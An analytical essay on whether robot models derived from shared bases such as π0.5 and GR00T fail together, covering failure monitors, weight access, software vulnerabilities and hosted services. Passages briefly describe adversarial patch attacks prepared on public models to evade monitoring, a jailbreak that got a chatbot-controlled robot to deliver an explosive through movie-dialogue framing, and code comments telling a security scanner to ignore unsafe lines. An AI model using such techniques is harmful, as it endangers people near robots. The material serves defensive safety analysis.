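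An attacker can also work on a hosted model directly. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) considers an attacker who has no weights but can send a model images and instructions and see the movements it returns. The developer can watch for such requests, but an attacker who works on a public relative never contacts the hosted model, as Pang and colleagues point out. Publishing π0.5 may therefore have made this monitoring less useful for later models. But Physical Intelligence can measure the remaining risk by preparing patches on π0.5 and testing them on its newer models before customers' robots depend on them.

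## Do derivatives of one model make the same ordinary mistakes?

Robots can also make the same ordinary mistakes, such as dropping a glass or picking up the wrong one, for reasons unrelated to a shared base model. Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. The most likely causes so far are hard tasks and similar fine-tuning recordings, and no result isolates the effect of a shared base model.

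### The test that would settle it

Suppose two kitchen-robot makers fine-tune π0.5 and two others fine-tune GR00T N1.7. For each base model, one maker uses recordings from homes and the other from restaurants. A laboratory runs all four models on one robot, from the same starting scenes, and notes which model failed on which attempt. It can then calculate H, the ratio of actual joint failures to those expected by chance, for each pair of models.

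| Pair of models | Base | Recordings | Possible causes of joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (home) and π0.5 (restaurant) | Same | Different | Base, hard tasks |
| π0.5 (home) and GR00T (home) | Different | Same | Recordings, hard tasks |
| π0.5 (home) and GR00T (restaurant) | Different | Different | Hard tasks |

If H were 2.0 in the first row and 1.4 in the last, the shared base would be the best explanation for the difference. If H were 1.4 in both, the shared base would add nothing to it. "Hard tasks" here includes anything else all the models have in common, such as public data that both developers used.

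The laboratory should also run each model twice from every scene. Models like π0.5 start each movement from random noise, so the same model can succeed on a scene once and fail the next time. The H between a model's two runs gives a ceiling for judging its H with related models.

Measuring this takes many attempts. If two models each fail 20% of the time, we would expect 40 joint failures in 1,000 attempts if their failures were independent, and 60 if H were 1.5. In 100 attempts, we would expect 4 and 6, a difference that could easily be luck.

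Each of the closest studies has part of this design. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) matched the starting conditions. It ran four models through 15,000 simulated attempts on LIBERO, formed 3,600 matched pairs and sorted them by whether both models succeeded, one did or neither did. The paths of the robots' hands were typically 1.2 cm apart when both models succeeded and 3.8 cm apart when only one did. They were even further apart when both failed, which may mean the models failed in different ways, but there were too few such pairs to be sure. The study was not designed to measure the effect of ancestry.

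### How much a hard task can explain

*FailPoint-X* (2026) supplies another part of the design by running several retrained versions of a VLA from the same 437 simulated starting positions. In 51 of these positions, the simulation failed its own physics check before any model had moved the robot. Two of the versions each had a physics fault in 13.3% of positions. If the faults were independent, both versions would have one in 1.8% of positions, but both had one in at least those 51 positions, or 11.7%. H is therefore at least 6.6, almost entirely because of failures that the models did not cause.

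On the other 386 positions, the same two versions failed 50.3% and 47.7% of the time. If these failures overlapped as much as possible, H would be almost 2. Calculating the actual value would require a list of both versions' outcomes from each position, which may be the quickest way to get a first estimate of H for closely related models.

Hard tasks raise H on real robots too. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), Yu and Qiu fine-tuned π0.5, SmolVLA, ACT and X Square Robot's Wall-X on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks. They gave each model 20 attempts at each task on a cheap SO-101 arm, for a total of 320 attempts. They did not match the attempts between models, so nobody can calculate H attempt by attempt. But the failure rates are enough to calculate what H would be if the models had only the difficulty of the tasks in common.

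| Task | ACT | SmolVLA | Wall-X | π0.5 | All four fail, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a pen | 25% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 0.02% |
| Sort blocks by color | 100% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Pack snacks in a box | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% | 25.5% |
| Put a pen in a holder | 50% | 55% | 20% | 35% | 1.9% |
| **Average** | 66.25% | 67.5% | 48.75% | 43.75% | **28.2%** |

The last column gives the product of the four models' failure rates on each task. Averaged across tasks, all four would fail together 28.2% of the time. Multiplying the models' average failure rates instead gives 9.5%. H is 28.2 divided by 9.5, or about 3, for four separately developed models. H is this high mostly because of color sorting, which hardly any of the models could do.

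The mistakes also looked alike. With every model, at least 91% of failed attempts involved an unstable grasp, and at least 91% involved the robot repeating a movement without making progress, with many attempts showing both. ACT does not start from a robot foundation model, so an inherited flaw can't explain why it failed in the same ways as π0.5. The arm is a more likely cause, since Yu and Qiu describe imprecise motors, play in the joints and jittery movement.

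The models differed more in how often they recovered after something went wrong. π0.5 recovered in 8 of 26 cases and Wall-X in 8 of 39, but ACT recovered in only 2 of 31 and SmolVLA in 1 of 31. Two robots could therefore fumble the same kind of glass, but only one might break it.

### Four models with the same recordings

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) fine-tuned π0.5, GR00T N1.6, SmolVLA and ACT on the same 449 episodes (about 13 hours) of a robot arm moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. In the tests, a scheduler picked the next model at random, and the operator did not know which one was running. The four models completed 599 test episodes in total.

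π0.5 and GR00T were statistically indistinguishable. Both worked at 13% to 14% of the pace of a person operating the same arm by remote control. For all four models, most episodes ended because time ran out.

The more dangerous failures varied across the four models. ACT lost 5.7% of items outside the work area, the highest rate, but had the fewest safety stops, in which the operator halts the robot. SmolVLA had the most. The paper gives two rates for safety stops, 12.2% and 18.6% of episodes for SmolVLA and 0% and 2.0% for ACT, but the order is the same in both. Training on the same recordings evidently did not make the models equally likely to alarm the operator.

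All four did worse when the camera and the destination bin were on opposite sides of the workspace, with the other bin partly blocking the camera's view. GR00T's completion rate fell from 57.8% to 35.6%, while π0.5's fell only from 51.1% to 45.0%. Similarly, a new kitchen layout could cause trouble for every maker's robots in the same week, but much more for some brands than for others.

*PhAIL* can't show whether derivatives of the same model fail together, because it includes only one derivative of each base model. The objects also started in different positions for each model, so individual attempts can't be matched. The tie between π0.5 and GR00T isn't evidence of shared mistakes, because models with equal scores can make different mistakes, as Ash and π0.5 did. The fine-tuning methods also differed. For example, GR00T's vision and language parts stayed frozen, while every part of SmolVLA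 could change.

### A mistake that fine-tuning may create

Suppose a robot's training recordings from a particular kitchen always show it picking up the glass. A customer in that kitchen asks for the mug, and the robot picks up the glass anyway.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found this behavior in four models. Two are VLAs with different backbones, π0.5 (PaliGemma) and GR00T N1.7 (a version of Cosmos-Reason). The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world action models from other teams. In each test, the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object, which was visible and within reach. In simulation, the models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts and the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of attempts and GR00T in 94.2%.

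The models had registered the new word. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of π0.5 and GR00T, and it could identify the requested object almost perfectly. But this information had little influence on the movement. Before fine-tuning, the internal numbers for an instruction depended mostly on which object it named, but afterward they depended mostly on the scene. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove what caused the behavior, but it points to fine-tuning more than to the base models.

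One possible reason, judging from the recordings, is that each scene in the LIBERO tasks the team used for this test comes with only one task, so a model can succeed without using the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) tested this with a model that received only images. That model succeeded in 99.6% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 98.8% for the full model. On another group of LIBERO tasks, where the same scene can come with several instructions, the image-only model succeeded in 9.8% of attempts and the full model in 97.4%.

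*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports the same tendency under a wider range of changes. On the same 381 tests, π0.5 repeated a behavior from its training 69% of the time and GR00T N1.7 73% of the time. The share of tests on which both did so must be between 42% and 69%, so H is between 0.83 and 1.37.

If several makers record only one task per scene, their robots could all learn to ignore the customer, whichever base models they chose.

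Clutter is another problem that several VLAs share. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T N1.5 and EO-1 in simulation. Metamorphic testing compares two runs of the same task instead of checking one run against a correct answer. The team started with a task the model had completed, changed one thing and measured how far the robot's path shifted. The five changes were a synonym in the instruction, an irrelevant object 10 cm from the target, different lighting, a negated instruction ("don't pick the apple") and a new position for the target. The path should stay nearly the same after the first three and adapt after the other two.

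When the team counted only discrepancies of about 30 cm or more, the irrelevant object caused the most discrepancies in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task. For each robot, all five models had learned from the same recordings, so the shared weakness could come from those recordings or from a general difficulty with clutter. At this threshold, the robot failed its task in only 62% of the cases where its path differed from what the team expected.

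The models also didn't face the same tests. The team tested each model only on tasks it could already do, so EO-1 started with 728 cases and OpenVLA with 116. But the team fixed the random seeds and published its code, so other researchers could pick out the cases that several models had passed and calculate H for those.

### Do relatives fail more alike?

Two sets of results include related models, and neither shows a clear family resemblance.

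*PACE-Bench* (2026) breaks failures down by stage. OpenVLA and UniVLA both descend from Prismatic-7B, while π0.5 does not. Of OpenVLA's 110 failures, 29.1% happened before the grasping stage, compared with about 11% of UniVLA's 35 and none of π0.5's 10. All three models failed most often when placing or inserting the object. UniVLA's mix of failures was about as close to π0.5's as to OpenVLA's. Skill seems to explain this pattern better than ancestry, because better models get further before they fail, though ten failures are weak evidence about π0.5.

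The other results come from *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), which compared π0.5, π0-FAST, π0, a version of PaliGemma and GR00T N1.6 on 120 simulated tabletop tasks. All five were fine-tuned on a public dataset called DROID, and all except GR00T have a PaliGemma backbone. When nine types of task are ranked by each model's success rate, π0-FAST's ranking has a correlation of 0.89 with GR00T's but only 0.63 with π0.5's. This is the opposite of what we might expect if a shared backbone led to shared weaknesses.

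This is weak evidence, since some types include only six tasks and the types overlap. Yang and colleagues ran ten attempts per task but recommend at least 100 for comparing models on individual tasks. Calculating H would not help much either. Because π0.5 failed 72% of the time and π0-FAST 84.5%, their H must be between 0.93 and 1.18, however closely their failures match.

The tasks are achievable. On NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, a newer system called AMP1 has an 86% success rate, compared with 28% for π0.5. Many of the failures that these five models share are therefore due to the models' limits, unlike the failures caused by broken starting positions in *FailPoint-X*.

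Models from different developers can also fail on different tasks. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies* (2026) reports that GR00T N1.5 turned off a stove in 55% of attempts and π0.5 in 5%. When a separate network chose between the two models' proposed movements, the robot succeeded in 70% of attempts. Across 18 tasks, the combination succeeded in 75.8% of attempts, compared with 71.1% for GR00T alone and 73.9% when the same kind of network chose only among GR00T's proposals. The second model therefore added only about two percentage points.

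Repeating this experiment with two derivatives of π0.5 would be an easy way to test the effect of shared ancestry. If the two derivatives fail on mostly the same attempts, adding the second one should help even less.

### What follows for the inheritance rate

None of these results gives a value of r for ordinary mistakes. To measure it, researchers would have to find a flaw in a base model, fine-tune that model in several ways and count the derivatives that still had the flaw. Most of the studies tested one derivative per base and did not first check the base for the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues' work with planted faults comes closest to such a measurement.

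The results do show that the earlier calculation leaves something out. The chance that two robots fail together in a given condition is roughly

b + q · s² · r²

where b is the chance that both fail for reasons other than a flaw inherited from a shared base. In the break-even example, q · s² · r² was 0.9%. If b were 5%, a number chosen only for illustration, the total would be 5.9%, and removing every inherited flaw would lower it only to 5%.

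A large b weakens the case against open weights in particular. If makers switched to hosted models or trained their own, their robots would still struggle with clutter, and would probably still ignore instructions if the makers kept using the same kind of recordings.

But b could be large in a benchmark and small for the failures that matter most. These tests use common objects, and the models often fail half the time or more. A flaw like the one with the clear tumbler might affect one attempt in a thousand before the tumbler goes on sale, and more afterward. Neither 20 attempts with a pen nor 1,200 on RoboLab would be enough to show whether the derivatives had inherited it.

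## What can a maker check and repair when it holds the weights?

A maker that holds the weights can look for a rare flaw inside the model, without waiting for it to show up in tests, and retrain the part that causes it. If makers do this, fewer base models should have serious flaws when robots start using them (a lower q), and fewer derivatives should keep those flaws (a lower r). So far, researchers have mostly used this access to help a robot notice that it is failing, which limits the damage but leaves the flaw in place. Some of the best evidence on whether makers actually inspect models before they sell robots comes from security flaws in the software that runs the models.

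### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What a maker can check | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The movements or text that come back for chosen images and instructions | The instructions, plus whatever the developer's fine-tuning service allows |
| Downloaded weights | Also the activations and gradients, on a version that never changes | Any parameter |
| Weights and training data | Also whether the recordings include a particular object or situation | Also the data for a new base model |

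Suppose a maker of kitchen robots hears that clear tumblers cause problems. With a hosted model that produces movements, it can send pictures of tumblers and check whether the movements would reach the rim. With the weights, it can photograph a table with and without the tumbler, run both pictures through the vision encoder and compare the tokens. If the tokens are almost identical, the maker knows it has to retrain the encoder, and it can test the retrained encoder on the same two pictures.

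A maker that holds the weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output. Attackers use gradients to prepare patches, and a maker can use them to search for scenes that make its own robot fail. The retraining that partly protected OpenVLA's encoder against EDPA patches also needed access to the weights.

A maker can get the weights for all four open families. It can also search all the robot recordings used to train OpenVLA and SmolVLA, but only those the developers have published for π0 and GR00T. Searching SmolVLA's recordings still wouldn't settle the tumbler question, because its encoder wasn't trained on them. The maker would have to search the images used to train SmolVLM-2.

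### Reading a failure from inside the model

The most detailed method for using a robot model's internals is MIND, which Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tested on OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA 2.0 and π0.5. Each number in a model's activations mixes many things together, so MIND first separates them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a list of activations, x, as a sum of a few directions, u, from a much larger set:

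x̂ = b + Σ αᵢ · uᵢ

Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ αᵢ

so the network has to reproduce x closely while keeping most of the strengths, α, at zero. For OpenVLA, the set contained 16,384 directions, called features, and about 50 of them were active at a time.

The team then gave features names from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature got a name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active, and the name had to pass the same test on new recordings.

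While the robot works, MIND records whether each named feature is active, how often it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on and off. A simple statistical model, fitted to successful and failed attempts, adds these numbers into a score. If the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row, MIND raises an alarm. Because the score is a sum, MIND can list the features that raised it most. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the robot is probably closing its gripper too early.

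The table gives the results for the main version. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The false alarm rate is the share of successful attempts that set off the alarm.

| Model and tasks | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three groups of simulated tasks | 0.89 to 1.00 | 3% to 5% |
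| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 3% |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0, pressing a bell (simulated) | 0.72 | 2% |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0, lifting a pot (simulated) | 0.58 | 4% |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.70 | 13% |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0% |

The result for lifting a pot was poor because the team scored only the opening frames of the LingBot-VLA attempts, and most of the failures happened later, after both arms had grasped the pot.

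On the real robot, the uncertainty ranges for the main version's scores include 0.5. There were only 19 attempts at the stove task and 22 at the cup task, and the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little failure to detect. The best of several variants that the team had specified in advance scored 0.84 on the stove task, where it caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, and raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts. It scored 0.70 on the cup task, where it caught every failure involving the second cup and none involving the first.

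A monitor that used all of π0.5's activations, without naming anything, did almost as well in simulation (0.988, with 6% false alarms). The names mainly add an explanation, and the explanations are not yet reliable. A language model turned MIND's record into a short note, which identified the right kind of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and 3 of 8 for the stove task. A maker that relied on these notes would often repair the wrong thing.

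Editing the features directly would be risky too. When Ahmed and colleagues forced a feature to stay active in OpenVLA, the arm moved in the direction the feature's name predicted for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. In π0.5, the arm moved the opposite way, and forcing the feature for one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The team forced features only to test their names, and MIND has no method for correcting a failure.

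Even if the monitor performed as well as it did in simulation with π0.5, it would raise many false alarms on a reliable robot. It caught 99% of failures in a test where the team had moved objects until 30% of attempts failed. If a robot fails in 1% of attempts and the monitor performs equally well, 1,000 attempts will produce about 10 correct alarms and 30 false ones. A maker might accept that many false alarms for a robot carrying boiling water but not for one folding towels.

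A monitor also doesn't change q or r. If it stops four brands of robot before they knock over the new tumbler, no glass breaks, but all four brands still stop in the same week. A monitor that depends on the model's own activations may also miss this kind of flaw. If the encoder produces the same tokens for a clear tumbler as for a bare table, the activations look normal until the gripper closes without catching anything.

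### Could a hosted customer have the same alarms?

Other monitors need less access. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several on π0.5, using 600 simulated attempts. The table shows the AUROC for some of them.

| What the monitor uses | Monitor | All tasks | Tasks not used to train the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | FAIL-Detect (logpO) | 0.881 | 0.667 |
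| Movements | FIPER (ACE) | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| Activations, from successes only | FAIL-Detect (logpZO) | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| Activations, from successes and failures | SAFE-MLP | 0.930 | 0.896 |

A customer using a hosted model could run the monitors in the first two rows if the service returns movements. Access to the activations raised the best score from 0.881 to 0.930 on familiar tasks and from 0.843 to 0.896 on new ones. Some of this gain may come from extra training data, since SAFE-MLP also learned from 300 failed attempts. The activation monitor trained without failures did worse on new tasks than the one that used only movements.

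Bhardwaj and colleagues' own method is cheap for anyone who has the weights. They take recordings of successful attempts and label each moment with the fraction of the task still to go, 1 − t/T, where t is the time so far and T is the length of the recording. They then fit a linear formula that predicts this fraction from the activations. In use, the alarm score is

predicted fraction left − (1 − t/μ)

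where μ is the average length of a successful attempt. Ten seconds into a task that usually takes 20, half should be left. If the formula predicts 80%, the score is 0.3 and the robot is probably stuck. On six real tasks, the method had an AUROC of 0.78.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compared the two kinds of access more directly. One of their detectors needs the weights. It measures how far the model's last-layer features, f, are from those for its fine-tuning data, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

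(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The other detector needs only the planned movements. The robot gets each new chunk of movements before it has finished the last one, so consecutive chunks overlap. If they keep conflicting where they overlap, the detector raises an alarm.

On real robots running π0.5, the better detector depended on the task. In a precise task with blocks, the movement detector scored 0.95 and the feature detector 0.73, on a measure that combines how many alarms are correct with how many failures they catch. In a longer task with a drawer, the movement detector scored 0.62 and the feature detector 0.69. So a hosted customer that receives full chunks of movements could build the movement detector without help, and on some tasks it would be the better of the two.

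A robot's movements can also give no warning of a failure. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tested whether OpenVLA's movements became unstable under small input changes shortly before a failure. Predicting failures from this instability was no better than guessing, while a simple formula based on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.972. But failures are rare among a robot's steps, and the formula's area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to false alarms, was only 0.352.

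*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest results on a real robot. Its failure detector learns from attempts labeled only as successes or failures. Training pushes the highest score in each failed attempt above the highest score in each successful one, so the detector learns which moments matter without labels for them. With π0.5 on a real arm, it reached a balanced accuracy of 91% to 97%, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it didn't flag. However, the settings allowed false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful attempts, which is a lot for a product.

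Park and colleagues also tried using a general vision-language model as a monitor, which watches the video and needs no access to the robot model. On OpenVLA in simulation, its balanced accuracy was 71%, compared with 84% for their detector. It took 2.3 seconds per step, while their detector took a thousandth of a second.

A provider could offer all of these alarms to hosted customers, because it already computes the activations for each movement and could return a warning score with the movement. To fit the detector to a new task, the customer would have to send recordings, as it does for fine-tuning. The provider would probably not share the raw activations, because they might help a competitor copy the model. Customers would then get only the tests the provider chose to build, and they couldn't use the activations to check how well those tests worked.

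According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google's robot models can detect a person entering the robot's work area and are designed to stop. Google says this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system and that it hasn't tested the models on every make of robot. The robot maker would have to do the rest of the testing, with less access to the model than a maker that uses π0.5 has.

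### Who does the checking?

Bhardwaj, Seligmann, Ahmed, Park and their colleagues all work at universities. Their studies support one part of the case for open weights, that outsiders will examine a model if they can. The studies provide little evidence about robot companies, which may inspect a model thoroughly and publish nothing.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction for open-weight models in general. Open weights allow more research and testing, but a rigorous science of managing the risks also needs openness about methods and evaluations. When a maker tests its derivative privately, its own customers benefit, but nobody else learns the results.

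How much work an inspection takes depends on the method. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their progress probe on up to 50 successful recordings per task, which a small maker will often have from fine-tuning. SAFE also needed 300 failed attempts, which a maker would have to collect by letting a robot fail. For MIND, Ahmed and colleagues used three to four million sets of activations for each group of OpenVLA tasks, and a simulator labeled every frame. On the real robot, they had to build an automatic labeling system from joint sensors and object detection. A company with a few engineers could manage the probe but would need a research project to use MIND.

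The company Tensor Auto posted a copy of π0.5 that restores missing language embeddings, which shows that an outside user can find and correct a defect in a published version of a shared model. Other makers benefit only if they notice the new copy and switch to it.

### Security flaws in the shared software

The best-documented checks concern the code around the models. LeRobot can run a model on a separate computer that exchanges data with the robot over a network. The software loaded incoming data in a format called pickle, which can contain commands that the computer runs during loading, and it didn't check who had sent the data. Anyone who could reach the right network port could therefore take over the computer running the model or the one controlling the robot.

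This flaw doesn't depend on the weights. PyPI, the main index of Python software, lists π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and SmolVLA among the models that LeRobot runs, so makers with different base models could all be open to the same attack.

According to The Hacker News (2026), a user called chenpinji reported the flaw in December 2025. LeRobot's developers acknowledged it in January and said they would have to rewrite most of that part of the code. Valentin Lobstein, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found the same flaw independently. It was still unfixed in late April. Lobstein also pointed out comments in the code instructing an automated security checker to ignore the dangerous lines.

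Steven Palma, who leads the technical work on LeRobot, said it had mainly been a tool for research and prototypes, so "deployment security hasn't been a strong focus until now". Palma added that the community can help find and fix security problems because the project is open source. The evidence fits both points, since outsiders found the flaw twice, but public code and a public report were not enough to get it fixed quickly.

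GCVE (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists every version up to 0.5.1 as affected. The developers had planned a fix for version 0.6.0, which came out on July 7, about seven months after the first report. Hugging Face's release announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), doesn't mention the flaw. It says that GR00T N1.7 replaces N1.5 and that anyone who still needs N1.5 should stay on version 0.5.1. A maker that follows this advice for robots built on N1.5 will keep using an affected version, but it can still protect itself by not using the network feature or by blocking outside access to it.

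NVIDIA's own GR00T software had a similar problem. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that let an attacker on the network take full control of a computer without logging in. A researcher at the security company Trend reported it in May 2025, and NVIDIA had issued an update by the time the details became public in August. In November, another flaw turned up in the same component, so the first repair had evidently not uncovered everything wrong with it. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T* (2025) lists this second flaw and a third that let attackers bypass the login check, with updates available for both.

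These cases are only partial evidence about inspecting weights. Lobstein could find the LeRobot flaw by reading code, and a company with a hosted model could publish its code while keeping the weights private. Software flaws are also easier to track, because a maker can look up its version of LeRobot in a database to see whether it is affected. If somebody reported that π0.5 mislocates clear tumblers, a maker couldn't tell from the name of the base model whether its own derivative had kept the flaw, and would have to test it.

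### One good audit for everyone

Small makers may not need to inspect the base model themselves. If one capable laboratory examines π0.5 and publishes its tests, every company with a derivative can run them.

LeRobot already makes some of this possible. Version 0.6.0 can run nine families of simulated tests with one command. One of them, LIBERO-plus, contains about 10,000 variations of standard tasks, including changes to lighting, camera position and the wording of instructions. The developers also checked that their version of GR00T N1.7 gives the same outputs as NVIDIA's original for the same inputs, so makers that use LeRobot's version don't have to repeat that check.

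However, makers that all rely on one audit will also miss the same flaws. Suppose a public audit finds 80% of a base model's flaws, and two makers repair everything on the list. Both robots then keep the same 20% of flaws. If each maker instead runs its own weaker audit, which independently finds a random 60% of the flaws, each robot keeps 40% of them, but on average only 16% remain in both. The separate audits leave twice as many flaws in each robot but slightly fewer shared ones.

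The makers would do best to run separate audits and exchange the results. A flaw would then survive only if both audits missed it, so each robot would keep 16% of the flaws. Open weights make the exchange more useful because each maker can repair its own copy. But the 16% figure assumes that the audits miss flaws independently, which may not be true if both makers rely on LIBERO-plus.

An audit of the base model also can't cover everything in a derivative. Fine-tuning may teach a robot to ignore its instructions, as it seems to have done with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and an audit of the base model wouldn't detect this. An audit can't include objects that don't exist yet, either. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues that no factory test can predict what a model trained on internet data will do with a new object in a messy home. Testing is still useful, since a maker can test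 many kinds of transparent object before a particular tumbler goes on sale. But tests will always miss some failures, so a robot also needs protection that works after the model has made a mistake.

### Protection outside the model

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, Science Robotics, 2026) argues that robots need several layers of protection that take the situation into account. Chatbot developers train models to refuse requests that are harmful in almost any situation, such as instructions for building a bomb. But the same robot movement can be harmless or dangerous, depending on whether the robot is pouring hot water into a mug or onto someone's hand, for example. Training a model to refuse can also fail. In one test, researchers got a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as movie dialogue.

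GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) proposes layers of safeguards. One is a set of explicit written rules for the model, which even a hosted customer can add if the service accepts long instructions. Another is a series of safety checks at different stages of the system, so that a single failure is less likely to get past all of them. These checks can sit outside the model and work with any kind of access. The team also wants developers to train models on data about which actions are safe. A maker that has the weights can do this training itself, while a hosted customer has to rely on the developer or its fine-tuning service.

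RoboGuard, an external check built by Ravichandran, Robey and Kumar (2025), uses a separate, protected language model to examine a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. In tests with attacks designed to produce harmful plans, it cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92% to below 2.5%, without making the robot worse at safe ones. But RoboGuard works only on robots that produce a plan. A model like SmolVLA goes straight from images to motor commands, so a robot that runs only such a model would need a different kind of check.

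*Open questions in physical AI safety* separates action safety, such as avoiding collisions and limiting force, from decision safety, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Simpler methods already handle action safety well, and they mostly don't depend on which model controls the robot. A force limit can keep the gripper from crushing a clear tumbler, or a finger, when the model gets the position wrong, though it won't help the robot find the tumbler's rim.

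External protection can reduce the harm from a shared flaw whether the weights are open or closed, as long as makers leave it switched on. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with access to an open model can easily disable external safeguards. They are mainly concerned about misuse, but a maker whose robots keep stopping for false alarms might be tempted to do the same. Makers could also introduce a new shared flaw through the protection itself. If four companies with different base models all used the same language model to check their robots' plans, a dangerous plan that it failed to recognize could get through at all four.

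## Is a closed hosted model a larger common cause, and how do fixes reach the robots?

Robots that run on a hosted model share the provider's servers, updates and terms of use as well as the model's flaws, so hosting is a larger common cause of outages and bad updates than open weights are. Hosting may still reduce the shared risk from a flaw that was in the model from the start, if the provider finds and removes it sooner than the makers of open derivatives would.

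### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

Physical Intelligence published the weights of π0 and π0.5, but it offers its newest models through a hosted service called the Pi API, whose beta opened on October 13, 2026. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a customer uploads recordings from its own robots, starts fine-tuning on Physical Intelligence's machines and runs the finished model through Physical Intelligence's gateway. The customer then uses the robot's failures to decide what to record next.

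Nearly 20 companies had tried the models by the time of the announcement. One of them, Actor, has an autonomous wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck on a commercial job, with nobody in the cab. Another, Almond, makes a two-armed robot called Axol. After four days of work with the API, Axol could remove the rough edges from spacers used in its own assembly. Physical Intelligence also works with Ultra, whose robots pack online orders.

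Most of these applications, though not necessarily the wheel loader, got their movements from Physical Intelligence's servers, and some had trouble with their network connections. A failure of the gateway would stop robots in Japan, Switzerland and the United States at the same time, while a bad connection in one warehouse stops only the robots there.

Customers can fine-tune hosted models too, so the inheritance rate, r, is below 1 for those models as well. The earlier break-even case compared an open base (s = 0.6, r = 0.5) with a hosted model that nobody had changed (s = 0.3, r = 1). If fine-tuning through the API removed a fifth of the flaws, the hosted model's r would be 0.8, and the open base would need an r of 0.4 to match it. But if the provider trains every customer's model with the same procedure, shared failures could be more likely than an r of 0.8 would imply.

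### Google's terms

Google offers its robot models on different terms. It hosts its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2. On July 30, it limited access to its movement model, Gemini Robotics 2, to early-access partners (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google introduced a newer movement model 103 days later, on November 10, and called it its most capable yet (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

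The hosted planner could be a common cause of failure even though it doesn't move any motors. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents it as a major advance in coordinating several robots, so losing the connection could leave a whole team without instructions.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) bars customers from using the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transportation, and tells them to use discretion in commercial and public settings. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, makes the user responsible for keeping the area around the robot safe. If customers follow these terms, an outage at Google should not delay a hospital's medicines. However, the ban also covers other areas where safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property, so a maker of kitchen robots that handle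 glass and hot water would have to check whether it applies to them.

Google's on-device model avoids the network problem, and the trusted testers who have it can adapt it considerably. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that, with more training data for each task, the model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the low-cost SO-101 arm and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a Dexmate robot. So r can be below 1 for this closed model too.

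Hosted robot models can also inherit flaws from general-purpose models. Google built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and ER 2's model card refers readers to Flash's card for known limitations. In October, Google replaced 3.5 Flash with 3.6 Flash for general use. Any weakness that 3.6 Flash corrected could remain in ER 2 until Google updates ER 2 separately.

### What else the customers share

An outage is the simplest case. Suppose a server is down 0.1% of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. If two robot makers run separate servers that fail independently, both will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. If both use the same hosted model, that rises to the full 8.8 hours. Makers that rent their servers from the same cloud company may lose much of the advantage of separate servers.

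The effect of a lost connection depends on the robot. An arm that receives its movements in chunks can finish the current chunk offline, but then it stops. Stopping is less safe when the arm is carrying a pan of hot oil from the stove to the counter than when it is holding a towel.

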